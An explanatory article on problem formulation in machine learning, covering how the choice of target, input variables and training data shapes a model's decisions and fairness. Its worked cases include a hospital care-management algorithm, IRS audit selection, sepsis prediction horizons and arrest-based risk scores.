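# Problem formulation in machine learning: how the choice of target, variables and data changes a model and its fairness

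## Turning a goal into a learning task

Most machine-learning systems that help institutions make decisions about people predict one column of a table from the other columns. A developer supplies past records and chooses the column to predict, and a training procedure searches for a rule that approximates that column's values on new records. Hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies rarely start with a goal stated in those terms. A hospital may want to help the patients who need help most, but its database has no column for "need". Problem formulation is the process of turning such a goal into a prediction task by deciding what the model will predict, from which information, on whose records, and how a prediction will lead to a decision. Each of these choices usually has several reasonable options, and the option chosen can determine who gets help.

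People with technical training find this step hard. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, describe a graduate class of 37 students, all of whom had already taken at least one machine learning course, who had to specify a prediction task in a field of their choice. In the group that picked organ transplants, some members wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, while others wrote that it would predict whether a person would receive one at a given hospital. A model of the second kind reproduces the hospital's past decisions, which may or may not be desirable.

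### The choices that come before training

For example, a hospital might have 200 candidates and room for 41 of them in a care-management programme, which gives extra attention to patients with complex conditions. The hospital wants to know each patient's need for care over the coming year, written Y*. Researchers call this a construct, meaning a quantity that people reason about and act on but cannot observe directly.

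In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) set out the remaining pieces in a scheme. The hospital has recorded outcomes, U, such as bills, admissions, emergency visits and diagnosis codes. Someone builds the target from these outcomes, Y = g(U), where g is the rule for doing so. One rule sets Y to next year's total cost. Another marks a patient as positive if she has two or more emergency visits, or a new diagnosis from a certain list. The model f then takes the input variables X, which are what the hospital knows about the patient on the day of the decision, and predicts Y.

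The number of possible targets grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no outcomes, used singly or in pairs joined by "or", give 55 targets (ten singles and 45 pairs), which were the options participants had in Guo and colleagues' user experiment. Much of the literature calls Y a proxy, because it stands in for the construct. A hospital that wanted to judge its quality of care would probably use readmissions, an example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which calls an imperfect fit between proxy and construct "proxy-construct mismatch". For the care programme, cost is the convenient proxy. A widely deployed algorithm predicted cost instead of need, and as a result Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

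Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, use the same kind of programme as their example and ask, among other things, whether the patients in the training data match those the hospital will see once the model is in use. If the programme already exists, some past patients were enrolled in it, and the care they received may have lowered their later costs, making them look in the records like people with little need. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write Y(0) for the outcome that a patient would have without the programme. The hospital wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without enrolment for a patient with characteristics X, but training on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever enrolment decisions the hospital made.

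A model can estimate E[Y | X] very accurately and still be the wrong model for the job. If the goal is to predict outcomes without enrolment in a care programme, the size of the error depends on which patients were enrolled in the past. In the synthetic care-management data that Zhang and Coston used, only about 0.9% of records belong to enrolled patients, so E[Y | X] can differ much from the expected outcome without enrolment only for the kinds of patient whom the hospital enrolled often. Analysts now ask large language models to write this sort of code, but the responses mostly don't address past enrolment unless the prompt raises the issue. The five newest models that Zhang and Coston tested addressed it in 3 of 150 health-care responses without a hint, and in nearly all responses once the prompt explained how the programme affects outcomes.

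Training also needs a loss function, ℓ(ŷ, y), which assigns a number to the harm of predicting ŷ when the recorded value is y. The training procedure looks for the f with the smallest average loss. With a yes-or-no target, the hospital could count every mistake as one point, or it could count a missed high-need patient as five points and a wasted place as one. The second option would produce a model that flags more people. With cost as the target, squared error gives great weight to the few patients with very large bills.

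The model's output is usually a score R, and a decision rule turns the score into a yes or a no. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the common rule as Ŷ = 1 if R > t, where t is the cutoff. Our hospital has little freedom in choosing t because its 41 places fix the cutoff at the 41st highest score, whereas a clinic with flexible capacity would have to debate where to set it.

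Finally, the hospital chooses which records to hold back for testing and what to compute on them. Average error over all 200 patients and the share of the 41 places that went to patients with Y = 1 are both sensible measures, but they can rank two models differently because average error includes errors on healthy patients far from the cutoff.

### Why data can test f but not g

Developers routinely test f by setting some records aside, predicting Y from X, and comparing the predictions with the recorded Y. Guo and colleagues point out that no such procedure exists for g, because Y* is not recorded.

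A model can score well on held-back records even when its label is faulty. Passi and Barocas (2019) explain why in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. The test records usually got their labels by the same process as the training records, so the score measures how well the model predicts the label and carries over any fault the label has. If a hospital's bills understate the needs of some group, they do so in both the training and test sets.

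For a yes-or-no target, let e be the share of patients for whom the prediction differs from Y, and d the share for whom Y differs from Y*. The share for whom the prediction differs from Y* then lies between |e − d| and e + d. It can be lower than the sum because two errors on the same patient cancel. If e is 10% and d is 20%, the error that matters is between 10% and 30%. The test set can be used to estimate e but not d, however large it is.

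The hospital could pay physicians to read a few hundred charts and rate each patient's need. This would probably be worth the cost, but the ratings would be another recorded outcome alongside U, with errors of their own. Someone who knows medicine and the hospital would still have to judge whether a given recipe follows need, and for which patients it does not.

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education, and several had hard cutoffs for predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to proceed with a project (AUROC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives; guessing gives 0.5). Participants were often more flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measured the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance can be reduced to a single number and validity can't. That seems right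 to me, though deadlines surely contribute too.

### How a car-loan project changed its target

Teams usually make these choices more than once, and seldom in the order above. Passi and Barocas followed a team that kept revising its target. One of the two worked from June to November 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than fifty interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history, and sells them to car dealers as leads.

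CarCorp wanted its dealers to keep buying leads, so its project manager set a goal of making the leads better. The staff then had to define a better lead. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person to whom the dealer could give a loan. Because dealers approve loans by different rules, the task became matching each lead with the dealer predicted to be most likely to finance it.

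The matching version needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them because they had little incentive to. The data scientists urged the business side to start collecting these records, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they had. Credit scores weigh heavily in loan approval, and CarCorp had scores for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. The new plan was to predict the scores of the rest.

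CarCorp had scores only as ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without the person's consent. Suppliers used different ranges, so one might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. While a data scientist worked on reconciling them, the business analysts proposed a simpler target. Market analysis and some trade lore suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The target became whether a person's score was above or below 500, and people above 500 counted as good leads.

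Even then, many leads fell in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the dividing line, and the models' accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell in advance whether it would help, and did not buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

The early changes of target came from thinking about what a good lead is, while the later ones came from missing records, incompatible ranges and a convenient threshold. Passi and Barocas report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of these later changes, yet the matching and credit-score versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives most people some chance of reaching a dealer, and it carries forward the dealers' past preferences. Under the 500 rule, a person with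 a lower score may reach no dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching is fairer. Someone mainly worried about bias among dealers could prefer the credit-score version because it might send dealers people unlike those they had financed in the past.

This is one project at one company. Passi and Barocas picked it because the formulation work was especially visible, but they saw similar dynamics in other projects there. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the habit is more widespread. One of the five strategies they list is "swapping", in which the data scientists they interviewed replaced one candidate target with another when the first ran into trouble.

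### Measuring how groups fare

To compare formulations, we need to measure how each group does under each one. Let A be a patient's group, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the hospital selects the patient.

- Selection rate: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), the share of the group that gets a place.
- True positive rate: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), the share selected among those whom the target marks as positive.
- False positive rate: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), the share selected among those whom the target marks as negative.

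Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues object that a decision-maker can meet this requirement by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups have different rates of Y. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

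The equalized odds difference measures how far a model falls short of that. Fairlearn, a software library for fairness measurement, computes by default the gap between groups in true positive rate and the gap in false positive rate, and reports the larger. Zero means equal rates and 1 is the maximum. (An optional setting reports the average of the two gaps, which gives a smaller number whenever they differ.)

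This example illustrates the measures with invented figures for the hospital's 200 candidates, 100 in each group. The 41 selected patients stay the same, and only the target changes, from "high cost next year" to "several active chronic conditions". For group 0, the counts happen to be the same under both targets.

| | Group 0, either target | Group 1, high cost | Group 1, several conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
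| Patients selected | 24 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Selected among Y = 1 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| Selected among Y = 0 | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 | 4 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Decisions that agree with Y | 88 | 89 | 89 |

The programme's equalized odds difference is 0 when measured against cost. It is 0.15 when measured against chronic conditions, the larger of the two gaps of 0.15 and 0.05. Accuracy is 88.5% in both cases, and the selection rates are also the same because their formula doesn't include Y.

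Equalized odds takes the target Y as given. Hardt and colleagues count it as a strength that a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, always satisfies their criterion, and it is a strength when Y is the true outcome. But when Y is calculated from hospital bills, a model that predicts Y perfectly still satisfies the criterion, however badly the bills reflect need in one of the groups.

### Fragility

A formulation is fragile if replacing one defensible choice with another greatly changes the predictions, decisions or fairness scores. To test for this, an analyst changes one choice, holds the rest of the formulation fixed, reruns everything that depends on that choice, and compares the results. The table shows this comparison for the target used in evaluation. Retraining the model on the new target would usually change the list of selected patients as well. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive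 Algorithms* (2026) calls the common practice of picking one reasonable proxy and treating it as Y* "brittle" because the measured performance can depend heavily on which proxy is picked.

Sampling error is a separate problem that arises because the hospital has these 200 patients rather than another 200, and it shrinks as records accumulate. In the table, the true positive rates under the second target are based on 20 patients in each group. The gap of 0.15 between them has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.014, but the gap would still be 0.15 under the second target and zero under the first.

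*Nonstandard Errors*, a paper in the Journal of Finance, measured this second kind of variation directly by having 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. Their estimates differed by sizable amounts, though less so for work that was more reproducible or rated more highly, and the participants underestimated the spread. Because the teams were testing hypotheses, the size of the effect does not carry over to prediction models. The same approach can still isolate this variation in prediction models, because when every team uses the same sample, any differences between their results come from how they did the analysis.

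A model that worked last year can also work less well because the population has changed since deployment. For example, the hospital may open a clinic in a poorer district, or a new drug may keep a whole class of patients out of the emergency room. Unlike fragility, which is detectable in the existing records when the model is built, this problem takes new records to detect.

The word "defensible" in the definition needs care because an analyst could always produce a large change by including an absurd target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* separates permissible proxies, each a reasonable stand-in for the intended outcome, from impermissible ones, such as a sensitive attribute or an outcome other than the one intended. Only swaps among permissible proxies count as evidence of fragility, and people can disagree about which ones qualify. A stable result also doesn't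 show that the target is a good one. If cost, admissions and emergency visits all understate need among patients who live far from the hospital, a programme built on any of the three will miss the same people, and swapping one for another will change little.

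## Choosing what the model predicts

A target can badly understate need and still rank patients correctly. If every patient's bill were 70% of the cost of full treatment, a hospital would choose the same patients for its care programme whether it ranked them by their bills or by the full cost. The ranking can change when bills understate need more for one group than for another. This uneven understatement is a form of label bias, which is systematic error in the target as a measure of the construct (a "label" is a recorded value of the target).

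### How a biased target moves a place from one group to another

Suppose groups A and B each have five patients, with needs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. "A5" is the patient in group A with a need of 5, and so on. A year of care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A but only $700 in group B, perhaps because patients in B live farther from a clinic and see doctors less often. The programme has four places.

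| Patient | Need | Cost | Gets a place by cost | Gets a place by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 5 | $5,000 | yes | yes |
| A4 | 4 | $4,000 | yes | yes |
| B5 | 5 | $3,500 | yes | yes |
| A3 | 3 | $3,000 | yes | no |
| B4 | 4 | $2,800 | no | yes |
| B3 | 3 | $2,100 | no | no |

The other four patients get no place under either ranking. The rankings differ on one place, which goes to A3 by cost and to B4 by need. B4 is sicker than A3, but B4's bill is $200 lower. Even a model that predicted all ten bills to the dollar would give the place to A3, so neither more records nor a better training procedure would help.

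If cost is k times need, with a different k for each group, then a cutoff of t dollars admits everyone whose need is at least t/k. A cutoff of $3,000 admits patients from group A if their need is 3 or more, but patients from group B only if their need is about 4.3 or more.

An analyst could easily miss this problem because the correlation between cost and need across the ten patients is 0.92, which most people would take as a sign of a good proxy. The harm also depends on the number of places. With six places, ranking by cost and ranking by need select the same people. With two, ranking by cost gives both places to group A, while ranking by need gives one to each group.

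### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found the same pattern in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like it to roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely examine such products, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, as well as the patients' later outcomes.

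The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

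To test for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

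The same comparison for cost, which developers had trained the algorithm to predict, showed almost no gap between Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

These findings fit together because Black patients generated lower bills at the same level of illness. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, they cost $1,801 less per year, and with the specific conditions held constant, $1,144 less. The sample averages give a rough sense of scale. White patients had 1.20 active conditions and cost $7,540, while Black patients had 1.90 and cost $8,442. Dividing cost by conditions gives about $6,300 for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients, a ratio of 0.71. (The calculation is crude, since people without chronic conditions also have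 medical bills.)

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why insured patients might still receive unequal care, such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their data can't separate these causes, but the target is flawed in the same way whichever causes are responsible.

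A hospital that checked only selection rates would have found no disadvantage for Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients scored above the cutoff in a given year. The disadvantage appears only when selection rates are compared with patients' health, because Black patients in this sample were sicker than White patients.

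### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team left race out of all three models, trained them on a random two-thirds of the data and evaluated them on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome that patients at or above the 97th percentile accounted for, and the share of those patients who were Black.

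| Training target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, as expected, and none does terribly on the others. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

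The much larger change given in the abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5% Black patients, came from a simulation rather than from retraining. The simulation started with the original algorithm's list of patients above the 97th percentile. It compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. It repeated these swaps until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

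The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows when it makes its list. It also made trades in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never moved up. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the health gap at the cutoff. The 26.7% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know what a different target would do. The starting points also differ, because the 17.7% comes from the commercial algorithm, whose developers trained it on national data, and the 14.1% comes from the team's own cost model.

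Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, so neither calculation describes actual enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients had been enrolled at random within each band of the score, at the hospital's actual rates, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the gap.

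### Limits of the study, and what came after it

The detailed results come from one hospital and compare two racial groups. The recorded number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. If undiagnosed conditions were more common among Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. The team also did not use the new models to enrol anyone. Its case for them assumes, as health systems already do, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

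After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their single-hospital analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and training process but replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Part of the improvement was expected because the new target included health, which the test measured, but the result shows that the company could remove most of the gap without rebuilding its product.

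When the study appeared, the researchers and the company were working on a better version for a future release. The case has since become a standard example in health research ethics. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how a proxy can encode unequal access to care.

### When the goal is to spend less

A hospital executive might argue that cost is the right target, and that no bias needs fixing, because the programme exists to contain spending. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since reducing costs was at least part of the programme's purpose, and note that cost was the industry's usual target. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

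A hospital's savings from a care-management programme are what a patient would cost without it minus what the patient costs with it, including the cost of running the programme. A patient can therefore have very high costs even when the programme would save little, for example if they are due for an expensive operation that extra nursing would not prevent. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes mainly prevent acute crises, and they increase spending on primary care and home health assistance. This makes avoidable cost a better target than total cost for an executive who wants to save money, and switching to it raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

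The retraining results also suggest that the conflict between saving money and serving need is small in this case. Patients picked by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, and those picked by the chronic-conditions model for 18.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the two are barely distinguishable. Avoidable costs are not the same as savings, because some crises would happen despite the programme. To measure savings directly, the hospital would need to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

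Sometimes the construct is total cost. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims wants to know what each group will cost, and if group B will cost less, a model that predicts this is correct. Total cost could also be the construct for the care programme if the programme saved the same fraction of every patient's bill. In the ten-patient example, a 20% saving would total $3,100 if patients were chosen by cost and $3,060 if they were chosen by need. The executive who cares only about money should then choose A3 over B4, which would save $40 more but leave B4 without help.

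Someone who objects to that choice is objecting to the goal, since the target measures the goal well. Similarly, Adebamowo and colleagues think reviewers should check construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures the intended construct, and also ask whether that construct is an ethically appropriate one to aim for. The executive can reply that the savings pay for other patients' care. Data on costs and health can show how much each side would give up, but they can't determine which goal the hospital ought to have. The executive's defence would be weaker coming from the manufacturer, because its algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

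### Predicting an amount or a yes-or-no answer

After choosing an outcome, developers must still decide whether to predict if it will happen or how large it will be. Tax authorities, for example, can predict whether a person has underpaid or by how much. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of understating the tax by $400 and another has a 30% chance of understating it by $40,000. A model that predicts whether people underpay ranks the first return higher for audit. Predicting the expected amount reverses the order, because the expected underpayment is $380 for the first return and $12,000 for the second.

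*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has historically used models that predict whether a taxpayer has misreported. The researchers trained their own models on about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS had picked taxpayers at random within strata. For the yes-or-no target, a misreport meant understating the tax by more than $200. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the simulated agency audited the top 0.644%, about 1.1 million people a year. The table gives the results for two kinds of model, both built from many decision trees.

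| Model | Target | Revenue per year | Audits finding no misreport | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes or no | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Yes or no | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |

Changing the target also changed who was selected for audit. With the yes-or-no target, the random forest selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and no one in the top fifth. When it predicted the amount instead, audit rates rose with income across almost the whole range, close to the pattern that would result if the agency knew what everyone owed. The random audits showed that high earners misreport more often and by larger amounts. Black and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no models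 miss them because misreports by people with lower incomes are easier to predict, so those people get the highest probabilities.

The team also tried to correct the yes-or-no random forest by adding fairness constraints during training. Requiring equalized odds across income groups cut its revenue to $0.53 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners for audit. Changing the target improved both revenue and the distribution of audits far more.

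However, taxpayers who had done nothing wrong would have reason to prefer the yes-or-no target. At 1.125 million audits a year, an agency using the random forest would audit about 39,000 people who had no significant misreport under that target, and about 262,000 under the other target. An audit takes up the taxpayer's time, causes worry, and can delay a refund needed for rent. An agency that wanted to avoid burdening honest people could reasonably choose the yes-or-no target and accept lower revenue.

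The revenue advantage of predicting amounts also depends on how the agency budgets. Audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, many of which the IRS conducts by post. Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million and went down each list until the money ran out. The audits selected by the random forest that predicted amounts then raised $2.2 billion, against $3.7 billion for the yes-or-no version. When they instead ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar of audit cost, which favours cheap audits, both targets produced lists made up almost entirely of people with lower incomes.

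Turning a number into a yes-or-no target also requires a threshold, such as the income threshold in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from census records. In the tax study, using a threshold other than $200 did not change the main findings.

### How far ahead to predict

Many targets include a time limit. For example, hospitals want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. A model's developers have to decide what counts as early. If onset occurs at hour T, a common target at hour t is Y = 1 if t < T ≤ t + h, where h is the prediction horizon. A patient who develops sepsis at hour 30 has positive labels from hour 18 to hour 29 with a twelve-hour horizon, but only from hour 27 to hour 29 with a three-hour one. Some developers shift the labels instead. *Multi-Subset Approach to Early Sepsis Prediction* (2023)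 shifts them by three hours, so the label for hour 5 is the patient's status at hour 8.

A short prediction horizon trains the model on the hours when the patient is visibly getting worse. A longer one gives staff more time to act, but the signs are fainter and overlap with those of patients who will recover. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between early detection and predictive accuracy.

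The horizon also changes how rare positive labels are. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) reports a dataset of 6.4 million hourly measurements from 123,413 intensive-care stays, 5,638 of which met the criteria for sepsis. If a six-hour horizon gave each of those 5,638 stays six positive hours, about 0.5% of the rows would be positive, and a twelve-hour horizon would double that share. The rarer the positives, the more false alarms staff must sort through for each real case, even if the model ranks patients equally well. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* shows how large this effect can be for a model called SepsisFinder. The model's AUROC stayed in a similar range across most groups of patients. Its average precision, which falls as false alarms make up more of the alerts, was 0.595 for hospital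 episodes of two days and 0.023 for those longer than ten days.

The definition of a target can exclude some patients. For its twelve-hour forecasting task, *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) excludes 426 stays in which the sepsis label was positive from the first recorded hour, because those records contain no identifiable onset. A negative label means that no onset was recorded within twelve hours, even if the record ends sooner. A patient who leaves the unit at hour 40 and falls ill at hour 45 would therefore be labelled negative at hour 38.

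With this many options, published scores are hard to compare. *DeepAISE* (2019) cites two earlier models that predicted sepsis four hours ahead, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.85, and explains that such methods can't be compared directly, partly because they use different labels and horizons.

Timing matters just as much in evaluation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sent alerts to doctors. The model sent an alert at some point in 2,253 (41%) of the 5,433 visits with sepsis. Within a six-hour window, the reported sensitivity (true positive rate) was 14.7%, and the median alert came at the moment of onset. Epic's second version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, where its correct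 alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the site.

The recorded time of sepsis onset depends partly on what doctors did. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis when a score of organ function worsens by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. In the records, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders both antibiotics and cultures, so a patient whose infection nobody suspects never has a recorded onset. Doctors' suspicions can also make a model appear to perform better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated a model using only predictions made before certain clinical orders. Under Sepsis-3, excluding predictions made after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC to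 0.75. Excluding those made after the orders for cultures and antibiotics did not lower it.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Hospitals have test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, lenders see repayment only on loans they made, and tax agencies find misreports only on returns they audited. Developers have to decide how to handle people with no recorded outcome.

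One option is to count a missing outcome as a negative. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and 20 people in each group have a certain disease. Doctors test 16 of the 20 in one group and 10 of the 20 in the other, and the test is always right. If untested patients count as healthy, the recorded rates are 16% and 10%, although both true rates are 20%. A model that predicts these labels perfectly will rate the second group as healthier because doctors tested fewer of its sick patients. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) identifies this as a source of label bias in clinical machine learning, and Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a label can record undertesting instead of disease.

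The other obvious option is to drop everyone without an outcome, which works only if the earlier decisions were unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the inputs. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records. A loan officer meets them and approves the 60 who impress her. Six of the 60 default. Twelve of the 40 she refused would have defaulted, but the bank never finds out. A model trained on the approved loans estimates the risk for such applicants at 10%, when the true rate is 18%. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model, it will approve people she would have turned away and lose more money than it expected. Testing the model on held-back records won't reveal the error, because they also contain only approved loans.

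An institution can avoid this problem by making some decisions at random. The IRS does so in its National Research Program, which produced the random audits that Black and colleagues used. The agency also had 791,900 ordinary audits from 2014 alone, more than ten times the number of random ones, but it had chosen those taxpayers because something about their returns looked wrong. Models trained on the ordinary audits could have made skewed predictions about everyone else.

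A bank would lose money on some of its random loans, and the IRS's random audits include many people it has no reason to suspect. A hospital could probably test a random sample of patients more cheaply, at least when the test is a simple blood draw. Random selection also doesn't correct for what the test or audit itself misses. Black and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even the random audits understate tax evasion by people with high incomes, so a model trained on the amounts those audits found would still tend to underestimate what the richest taxpayers owe.

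## Choosing the input variables

After choosing a target, developers decide which columns the model may use to predict it. With enough records, a useful variable improves predictions of the target and a useless one does no harm, because training gives it little weight. For this reason, many developers include every column they have. But Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when the target has label bias, an extra variable can improve predictions of the target and worsen predictions of the construct.

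### How an extra variable can hurt

Judges in the United States often use statistical risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. A judge wants to know about future criminal behaviour, but developers train the models behind these scores to predict future arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.

Suppose B is how much crime a person commits and Z is how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood, both measured as deviations from the population average. B and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The person's behaviour stays the same, so future behaviour, Y*, is also B. Past arrests are B + Z. Future arrests, the target Y, are B + 2Z, because the police have since concentrated their patrols even more.

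A model given only past arrests best predicts future arrests by multiplying past arrests by 1.5. A model also given policing (Z) can add it to past arrests (B + Z) to get B + 2Z, which is exactly the number of future arrests.

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and policing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on future arrests | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared error on future behaviour | 2.5 | 4 |
| Correlation with future behaviour | 0.71 | 0.45 |

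Adding policing removes all the error on arrests but increases the error on behaviour. Part of the squared error on behaviour comes from scale, since arrests vary more than behaviour here. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of only 1. But the larger model is also worse for a judge who only wants to rank defendants, because its predictions correlate less with behaviour.

For example, suppose two people both have past arrests 2 units above average. One lives in a heavily policed area (Z = 1), so her behaviour is 1. The other lives in an average area (Z = 0), so his behaviour is 2. The larger model predicts 3 for her and 2 for him. Its arrest predictions are correct, but it ranks the person who commits less crime as the greater risk. The smaller model gives them the same score.

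Policing is still useful because subtracting it from past arrests gives B exactly. A model trained on behaviour would therefore give policing a weight of −1, whereas a model trained on arrests gives it +1.

### When to leave a variable out

Let X be the variables already in the model and Z the candidate. Write Ŷ_X for E[Y | X], the best prediction of the target from X alone, and Ŷ_XZ for E[Y | X, Z], the best prediction from both. The theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives the change in squared error on the construct when Z is added:

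E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y* | X)]

The first two terms on the right together give the improvement in predicting the target, which is never negative. This improvement counts as a loss on the construct unless the last term offsets it.

The larger model's prediction equals the smaller model's prediction plus an adjustment, D, that depends on Z. Among people with the same X, the adjustments average zero. Expanding the square shows that they change the expected error on the construct by E[D²] − 2E[D·Y*]. The first term increases the error, and it grows with the size of the adjustments, whatever their direction. The adjustments can reduce the error only if they tend to raise the predictions of people whose Y* is high for their X. In the arrest example, E[D²] equals the improvement on the target, 0.5, and E[D·Y*] is the covariance, −0.5,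 so the error on behaviour grows by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, from 2.5 to 4.

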